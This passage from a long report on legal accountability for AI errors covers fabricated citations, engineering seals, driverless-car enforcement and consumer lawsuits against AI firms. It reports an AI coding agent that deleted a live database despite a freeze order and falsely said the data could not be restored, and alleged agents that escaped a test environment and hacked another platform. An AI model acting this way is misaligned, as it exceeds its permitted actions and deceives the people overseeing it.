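Contract also decided the outcome when the consulting firm Deloitte Australia gave the government a report containing AI fabrications. The employment department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for a review of the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, found references to publications that did not exist. The report also included an invented quotation from a judgment about Robodebt, an earlier scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

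A corrected version of the report, published in October 2025, disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

Management consultants in Australia need no licence, so no consulting board could have disciplined the team. Deloitte is also an accounting firm, and members of Australia's main accounting bodies must follow a code of ethics called APES 110. It requires competence and due care, and forbids members to be knowingly associated with false or reckless statements. An accountant who led the work could have breached the duty of care without knowing about the fabrications. But the code binds only members, and a consultant on the team with a background in law or computing might not be one.

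Other laws offered only partial help. Australian consumer law guarantees due care and skill in many services, but generally not in business services costing more than A$100,000. It also bans misleading conduct in trade, even if unintentional. The department could also have sued for negligence, since professional advisers can owe their clients a duty of care alongside the contract. To win compensation for misleading conduct or negligence, the department would have had to prove a loss, which was difficult if the recommendations were still sound.

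The most obvious gap was therefore in who the professional duty binds, and the contract filled it. A refund suits a client that paid for poor work, but it does nothing for welfare recipients who might have suffered if a false authority had changed the advice, because they had no contract with Deloitte. The refund also depended on an outsider checking the references, because the department had published the report with the errors in it.

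### Senior managers and technology-neutral duties in the UK

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm gives regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

Regulators have used these powers over a technology failure. When TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready for the move. A manager who relied on an AI vendor's assurances without testing them could be in a similar position.

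The regime makes it less likely that a junior employee will take the blame for a system others chose. It is harder to apply when several managers share control. The head of risk may have approved an AI system that the technology department bought for the lending business, and each manager can argue that another should have caught the fault. It is also unclear what counts as reasonable steps when nobody at the bank can inspect the model's reasoning.

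The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK firms treat customers, has relied on this regime and on its *Consumer Duty* instead of writing special rules for AI. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. FINRA and the OCC also argue for *technology-neutral* duties, which apply whatever tool a firm uses. A customer who loses money through false advice has the same complaint whether an employee or a chatbot gave it. A rule written for today's chatbots would also date quickly, and firms might take it to allow anything it leaves out.

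An Australian case supports this argument. In *ASIC v. RI Advice* (2022), the Federal Court held that a financial firm had breached its general licence duties by managing cybersecurity risks badly, although those duties did not mention cybersecurity. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Law at the Speed of AI* but argue that existing legal systems can't deal with AI agents without new technology that links each agent to a responsible person. Their argument is more persuasive when agents from different companies act together, because it may be hard to discover whose agent caused the harm, than when a bank deploys its own chatbot and is easy to identify.

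*RI Advice* also shows how slowly a general duty can become clear, since the security incidents began in 2014 and the court did not rule until 2022. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. More than three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. The committee accepted that existing rules applied but wanted the Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of 2026, how consumer protection rules cover AI and who within a firm should answer for harm caused by AI. It also called for stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks.

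The committee's request for guidance is modest and well founded. Neutral duties already cover most of the errors that banks, brokers and advisers make with AI, but a senior manager deciding now whether to approve an AI adviser needs to know how much testing is enough. Regulators could explain this in guidance without replacing the duty, provided they are willing to enforce the duty when a firm ignores the guidance. The US agencies gave up such enforcement for their model-risk guidance when they promised not to criticise banks for departing from it.

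## Engineering duties, from the professional seal to driverless cars

British financial regulators require a firm to name the manager responsible for each part of its business. American engineering law goes further and assigns responsibility for each document. An engineer who puts her professional seal on a plan takes responsibility for it, whether a colleague or an AI system drew it. But most American engineers and nearly all software developers never seal anything.

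### How the seal works

An engineer usually needs an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passes in two exams to get a licence from a state board. A licensed engineer's seal is a stamp or digital mark with her name and licence number, which she signs and dates. Building departments generally refuse permits for larger buildings unless an engineer or architect has sealed the plans.

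An engineer may seal only work that she did herself or that others did under her *responsible charge*, meaning her direct control and personal supervision. Sealing drawings that others finished without her supervision, known as plan stamping, is an offence even if the drawings are sound. The licensing board can reprimand her, fine her or revoke her licence. It usually doesn't have to prove that she knew of an error, which the lawyers' candour rule requires, or that anyone was harmed, which a malpractice lawsuit requires.

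Engineers approved other people's work too easily long before AI. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the roof on the same rods. In the steel fabricator's drawings, the lower walkway hung from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved those drawings without calculating whether the connections would hold. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who managed the project, lost their Missouri licences. Gillum argued that he had properly left the work to others, but a state appeals court upheld the discipline in 1988.

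### An ethics opinion on AI-drafted plans

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership association, has an ethics board that gives opinions on situations described to it. The ethics board cannot take away a licence, but state boards enforce similar duties. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer whose usual reviewer had retired. He used AI to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure.

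He checked the report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles. He gave the plans only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that some dimensions did not line up and that the plans left out safety features required by local regulations.

The ethics board criticised the report because the engineer had uploaded the client's information to an open tool without permission and had left out necessary technical citations. It judged his handling of the plans unethical because he had sealed them without having kept responsible charge. It did not object to the use of AI itself.

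NSPE defines responsible charge as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Under this definition, the engineer, or people she supervises, must make the engineering decisions, and reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough. Read strictly, the definition would stop an engineer from sealing a design that an AI system had produced from a short instruction, however carefully she checked it.

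Yet the ethics board accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control because he had reviewed it thoroughly, although AI had written the first draft. The board's comparison of AI to an intern helps reconcile the two positions. Engineers who give work to an intern set the constraints, question the intern's recommendations and make sure they themselves understand the result. If they do the same with AI, they can let the software draw and calculate while they make the decisions that affect safety. The opinion is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, the board says AI's contribution warranted telling the client, but it concludes that there is no such obligation unless the contract creates one.

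The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors took a similar position on checking in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). The board treats AI as a tool and holds engineers responsible for whatever they seal. It says they should check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, and should not use AI for work they are not competent to do themselves. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate. The engineering firms' trade association, ACEC (2024), also recommends human review in its guidance, but says only that it "may reduce or eliminate" published mistakes.

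### A beam with the wrong load

Suppose Maya, a licensed structural engineer, asks an AI system to size the steel beams for one floor of a new library. Each beam is 20 feet long, rests on a support at each end and carries a strip of floor 10 feet wide. The floor weighs 50 pounds per square foot. The AI system adds 50 pounds per square foot for people and furniture, the usual figure for an office. But the floor will hold book stacks, and the usual US figure for those is 150 pounds per square foot.

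What matters most for such a beam is the *bending moment*, a measure of how strongly the load tries to bend it. For an evenly spread load, the moment is greatest at the middle of the beam:

greatest bending moment = load per foot × length² ÷ 8

| Floor use | Total load per square foot | Load per foot of beam | Greatest bending moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, as the software assumed | 100 pounds | 1,000 pounds | 50,000 foot-pounds |
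| Book stacks, as planned | 200 pounds | 2,000 pounds | 100,000 foot-pounds |

Engineers commonly give a steel beam about 1.67 times the strength it should need. A beam that barely met that standard for an office could withstand about 83,500 foot-pounds. Fully loaded shelves could bring it down despite the safety margin.

If Maya checks only the arithmetic, she will find nothing wrong, because the software calculated correctly from the wrong load. She would catch the mistake in a minute by comparing the load with the architect's drawings, which label the room. Repeating the software's steps is a nominal check that satisfies neither the Texas board's guidance nor NSPE's definition. Under NSPE's definition, Maya would be at fault for sealing the result unread even if the software had chosen the right load, because choosing the load is an engineering decision and nobody under her supervision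 made it.

It is harder to say how much checking is enough when the floor has 200 beams. If the software used the office load throughout, Maya could find that out by checking any one beam, but a spot check would probably miss an error in a single beam. Neither opinion says how many calculations an engineer must repeat, so a board would have to judge her work by what a competent engineer would have done, much as a court judges a doctor. Clearly, she should check the parts whose failure would be most dangerous and every assumption that affects the whole building.

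AI could also change how much time an engineer has for each set of plans she seals. Suppose she now spends 40 hours a week on ten sets, four hours on each. If her firm uses AI to produce 30 sets a week and she is still the only engineer sealing them, she will have 80 minutes for each. The seal would then put her at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a workload that her employer chose. She has more protection than the safety driver of a test car, because she can refuse to seal a plan, and nobody can build from it until she or another engineer seals it. Some states also license engineering firms, which lets a board act against the employer.

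Neither opinion cites a real disciplinary case over work that an engineer sealed after using AI, and no such case has become widely known. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that engineers are checking AI properly. Boards rely heavily on complaints, and a builder who notices a wrong dimension will usually ask for a corrected drawing instead of reporting the engineer. A board could also discipline an engineer for careless review without recording that AI had produced the work.

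### Engineers and programmers without a licence

Under the *industrial exemption*, most states do not require a licence for engineers who design products for their employer, such as a car or appliance manufacturer. Its defenders argue that the company tests its products and is liable when they injure someone, so a personal seal would add little. But an engineer who approves an AI-designed brake part may have no licence to lose. Without one, she can't refuse a manager's order to skip a check on the grounds that the licensing board would punish her.

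A 2018 gas disaster in Massachusetts exposed the weakness of a similar exemption for utilities. Workers for Columbia Gas replaced an old pipe but left the pressure sensors connected to it. As the pressure in the disused pipe fell, equipment responded by forcing more gas into the pipes still serving homes. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and injured more than 20. No licensed engineer had sealed the plans. Federal investigators recommended ending the exemption for gas work, and Massachusetts did so within months. Legislators knew which task had gone wrong and could write a narrow rule for it. Such a rule is harder to write for software that does thousands of different jobs.

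Most software engineers have no licence. A national licensing exam for them began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Employers did not ask for the licence, and few laws required one. Many programmers also doubted that their field had a stable enough body of knowledge to test. A company may update its software several times a day, whereas a bridge design changes little after approval.

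In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also produced a false message that he could not restore the data, which he later recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and offered a refund. The company then began separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

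Nobody in this case appears to have owed a duty that a licensing board could enforce. Lemkin was a customer, and Replit's programmers needed no licence to build the agent. Replit had duties under its contract and perhaps under consumer law, but those bind the company, not the people who decided to give the agent access to live data. Requiring a licensed engineer to approve that access might have prevented the deletion, since separating test data from live data is ordinary good practice. Requiring an engineer's seal would be excessive for a hobbyist's website, but the case for it is much stronger where software controls a gas network or a hospital's drug pumps.

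Lemkin knew which company to complain to, but nobody could identify the operator of the OpenClaw agent, which had used an invented human identity, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Licensing programmers would not have solved that problem, because a licence helps only when someone can connect the work to its holder.

### A traffic stop with no driver

Traffic law has long relied on a licence that almost every adult holds. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car but wrote no ticket because, as a police sergeant explained, officers could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation (Newsday, 2025). They told Waymo about the error and hoped the company would reprogram its cars.

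The rule on U-turns covered the occasion and the conduct, but the police could find no person it applied to. This was partly a matter of interpretation. California law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle with no one in the driver's seat as the person who causes its technology to engage, and a company can be a legal person, so police might have argued that Waymo was the operator. A 2017 Texas law was clearer, making the owner of the driving system its operator under traffic law.

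Parking tickets avoid the problem because an officer can leave one with the vehicle. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and almost as many in the first six and a half months of 2026. These figures give little reason to think that small fines changed the company's behaviour, though they do not show that its cars parked worse, because its service was growing.

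### California's notices of noncompliance

California had already passed a law, AB 1777, in 2024 to deal with moving violations. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV):

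1. The officer may speak to the company's remote operator and leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, or hands it to a company employee at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
2. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it.
3. If the officer believed that the car's driving put people at risk of injury, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, and the company then has 24 hours.
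4. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The DMV can also ask for video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. This information could be more useful than a fine because, unlike one human driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software may be present in every car that runs it, and one correction can reach the whole fleet.

But although the rule now binds the company, the procedure sets a consequence only for withholding the notice, not for the U-turn. A background paper for legislators, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), notes that the law specifies no penalty for a notice and leaves the DMV's response unclear. A human driver pays a fine and can lose her licence after repeated violations. Police also do not have to send the DMV a copy of the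 notice, so it depends on the company to report its own violations. Requiring officers to send a copy would be an easy improvement.

AB 1777 is stricter about cars that block the road. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Companies must now keep an emergency line that someone answers within 30 seconds, and a dispatcher can tell at once whether they have complied.

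### The permit as a company's licence

The DMV's strongest power is over the permits companies need to run driverless cars. Until 2026 its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit, and the California State Assembly counts two companies it had acted against, including Cruise, a General Motors company. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after accusing it of ending its video of the crash before the dragging. Like several of the lawyers who filed fake citations, Cruise got into more trouble over its account of the error.

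A penalty that shuts down a business is hard to use for smaller problems. Earlier in 2023, after Cruise cars blocked emergency vehicles and froze at junctions, the DMV could only persuade the company to halve its fleet. Regulations adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV order a company to run fewer cars, limit where and when they run, or put a human test driver on board.

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used this power to ban Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

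Waymo's driverless cars can return to California freeways once the company shows that they respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Until then, they can use ordinary streets. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states, where the California DMV has no authority. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

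The DMV based its public explanation on the incidents, so it is unclear whether any police notice contributed to the ban. The DMV acted quickly, without waiting for someone to get hurt, and its order applied to the company that could fix the software. But Waymo had already stopped freeway service in May after similar incursions, recalled its cars in June and resumed service in late July after updating the software. The DMV had imposed restrictions then too. A regulator can demand proof that a fault has been fixed, but it may not be able to test that proof until the cars are back on the road.

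### Two deaths and who answered for them

When a person sits behind the wheel of an automated car, that person is the obvious one to hold legally responsible for a crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside marked crossings. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

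Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because her job was to watch the road and she was not doing it. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. A criminal court could judge her few seconds of inattention much more easily than a series of design and staffing decisions made by many employees. Uber faced no criminal consequences, though it did settle with members of Herzberg's family.

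In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury divided the blame for a fatal crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Carrier Management, 2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

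McGee settled with the victims before trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Tesla's design and release of Autopilot had made it easier for drivers to stop paying attention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

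The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged the federal appeals court to cancel it or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that excessive punishment would discourage useful innovation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

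The jury thought the driver was mostly at fault, but it could also consider how the product had encouraged his mistake. The prosecutors in Tempe had to decide separately whether each possible defendant had committed a crime. This difference in procedure probably explains the different outcomes better than any change in attitudes to automation between the two cases. A civil verdict also requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and it can make a company pay without identifying the employee who made the bad decision. But civil cases can be slow, and the victims' case was still under appeal seven years after the crash.

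Removing the driver makes it harder to blame the wrong person, because a passenger in the back of a Waymo has no controls to operate. But people still help these cars from a distance. California's 2026 regulations distinguish *remote drivers*, who can steer or brake, from *remote assistants*, who advise a car when it meets a situation it cannot handle. Both need training and a driving licence, and the DMV accepts foreign licences, so they can work outside the United States. The regulations limit remote drivers' working hours only for heavy vehicles. A tired assistant who gives a stopped car bad advice could be the next person blamed for a system that someone else designed, unless investigators also ask who set the shift's length.

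## How regulators and civil courts use general powers against AI errors

California could order Waymo off its freeways because driverless cars need a state permit. A company that sells a chatbot, a lending model or software for hospital notes usually needs no such permit. When its product fails, officials and injured customers turn to laws that cover nearly every business, such as bans on unfair or deceptive practices, negligence and product liability. Investment advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Like a court's inherent power, these laws are broad enough to cover conduct nobody foresaw, but most of them don't require bad faith.

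### False claims about accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her decision. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test requires the FTC to prove intent.

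The agency used the ban against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In a settlement that became final in February 2025, the company agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The professional rules on competence and candour did not apply to DoNotPay because it was not a lawyer.

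States have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce. The Texas law forbids "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Texas applied it to Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' condition and treatment for staff at four or more major hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), the attorney general's office said the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

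To be 95% confident that the true rate of severe hallucinations was below one in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The result would also depend on who decided which errors were severe.

Pieces agreed to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. It paid no penalty and denied breaking the law, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). The company also complained that the state had misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. In its statement, which Alder quotes in *The HIPAA Journal*, Pieces pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. The lack of a common system makes the company's figure harder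 to disprove, but it also gave Pieces a good reason to explain the figure to hospitals before they relied on it.

Texas based its case on Pieces' claims about its errors. If Pieces had advertised no error rate, the state would have had a much weaker case against the same software. The settlement gave patients nothing, and the state did not announce finding any patient injured by a wrong summary.

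### Unfair lending models

Massachusetts went beyond advertising in its case against Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and at what price. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (July 2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. The office also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and sent refusal notices with inaccurate reasons.

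Regulation B already covers inaccurate reasons for refusing credit. But the state also objected that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. No specific rule covered how a student lender should test or train a model. According to the National Law Review, the attorney general relied on the state's consumer-protection law together with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Combining them let her treat the lack of testing as a violation. She had warned lenders in April 2024 that existing laws applied to AI, which makes it harder to argue that they lacked fair warning.

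Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, write policies on its use of AI and report regularly on its compliance. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that the agreement took the place of a court order. These terms are more useful than a fine alone because they change the decisions that future applicants receive. But the attorney general's announcement mentions no payments to people Earnest had already refused or overcharged based on the models.

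### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They shared lawyers and used long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. They also blame OpenAI for AI agents that hacked other companies, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

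The eight states suing OpenAI built most of their case on deception, so a court could compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew, without first deciding how safe a chatbot must be. New Mexico succeeded with this approach against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties for false claims about children's safety, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

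OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects its product's output and that the people harmed were already in crisis. It can also point to the version of ChatGPT for teenagers it introduced in August 2026. The free-speech defence is weaker against a claim about OpenAI's own advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

According to Newsroom America, the states also want courts to forbid OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless the company can guarantee that the models will share human values. This ban is much harder to justify as a remedy for deception. A court can order a company to stop making a false claim or to make its product match the claim, but consumer-protection law has no standards for testing whether a future model shares human values.

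Other states have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. In September, it asked for a temporary order to stop the company building new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). A federal judge had sent the case back to state court that month (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026), but that ruling decided only which court should hear it. Texas brought another consumer-protection case against OpenAI and Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and calling the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

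### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's online platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The complaint also cites an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Much of the rest of its opening quotes the AI companies' own leaders on the danger, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance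 that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under its "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can borrow a violation of almost any other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
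- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- putting advanced AI into use when it could cause a catastrophe
- using AI that breaks into other people's computers
- using AI that its developers could lose control of

The hacking claim is the easiest to tie to an existing law, because state and federal laws forbid unauthorised access to computers. But California's computer-crime law requires the person to act knowingly. The law does not treat an AI agent as having knowledge, and a developer that learned of the attack days later can argue that it did not know either. The same knowledge requirement that kept the candour rule from reaching careless lawyers may therefore protect the AI companies. No law clearly forbids research on self-improving AI, so the groups must challenge it as unfair, which is a vaguer standard, or as a public nuisance.

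A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health or safety. Courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make former manufacturers of lead paint pay towards removing the paint from homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers. Both cases concerned damage that had already occurred. The nonprofits can cite real hacking incidents, but a halt to all frontier development would mostly guard against harms that have not happened yet.

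To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the groups must also show that they lost money or property, a requirement for private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter an unfair practice, so the groups may qualify. If they win, they cannot recover damages under this law, but they could obtain a court order and perhaps the return of money the companies took from them.

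A judge would find it difficult to grant the request to stop development, even if the groups are right about the danger. California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when an order would require them to decide complex policy questions that belong to legislators or regulators. Here, a judge would have to define a frontier model, decide what evidence of safety was enough and supervise five companies' research. Competitors outside the case could continue their development. OpenAI made a similar point about the state suits when it called for industry-wide rules, "not just one company", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

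A narrower order would suit the law better, such as one forbidding a company to test agents with live internet access until it can detect an escape promptly. That order would respond to something that had happened, and a judge could tell whether the company had complied. No court appears to have ruled on any of these requests for orders against AI development.

The FTC has already reversed one broad use of its power. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to write fake reviews, although its complaint did not identify a false review that anyone had posted. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order because the complaint did not support it. A broadly worded ban can thus mean different things to successive officials, so it is a poor guide for a company planning years ahead.

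### The model weaknesses that Two Sigma knew about

In January 2025, the SEC announced a $90 million settlement with two investment advisers that operate together as Two Sigma. They use computer models to choose investments. By March 2019, their employees had recognised weaknesses that could hurt clients' returns, including poor control over who could change the models' settings. The advisers did not fix these weaknesses until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the advisers to make trades they would not otherwise have made.

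The SEC treated the delay as a breach of fiduciary duty, for which carelessness is enough. It also charged the advisers with violating a rule that requires written compliance policies and with failing to supervise the employee. The banking agencies' guidance on checking models did not apply because Two Sigma is not a bank. No specific rule covered how to control access to a model's settings, so the SEC relied on the general duty of care.

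During the SEC's investigation, Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money. This repayment makes the case unusual among regulatory actions. The firm neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The unauthorised changes had helped some clients and hurt others, so the firm could not defend them by citing good overall results alone.

The SEC's case was strong because employees had identified the weakness years earlier. The SEC would have had much more difficulty proving that the advisers were careless about a fault nobody had noticed, especially in a model that learns from data and changes over time. The duty also protects only an adviser's clients, so an investor on the other side of one of Two Sigma's mistaken trades would have no claim under it.

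### An airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a rare decision on who pays when a company's chatbot gives a customer false information. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt to book a flight at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked the flight and applied, but Air Canada refused the application.

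Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false statement made carelessly, and a loss from reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the airline's website, and that a customer has no reason to trust one page of it more than another.

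He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, which made the error easy to prove, but a customer without one would have needed the airline's records.

The decision gives little guidance on how carefully a company must test its chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about how the chatbot worked or what the airline had done to keep its answers accurate, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a reasonable effort would have been enough. The decision also does not bind other courts or tribunals. In the United States, a customer in Moffatt's position might lose a negligence claim because many states limit such claims for purely financial losses, but could also rely on contract or consumer-protection law.

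Warnings may also protect a chatbot's developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, did not believe the accusation and never published it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any loss. Air Canada's customers had received no comparable warning. If courts always accepted a warning as a defence, companies could avoid liability for chatbot errors simply by posting one.

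### *Garcia* and chatbots as products

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. To use it against an AI company, a victim must first show that software is a product. The European Union has passed a law that expressly treats software as a product, but in the United States the courts must decide.

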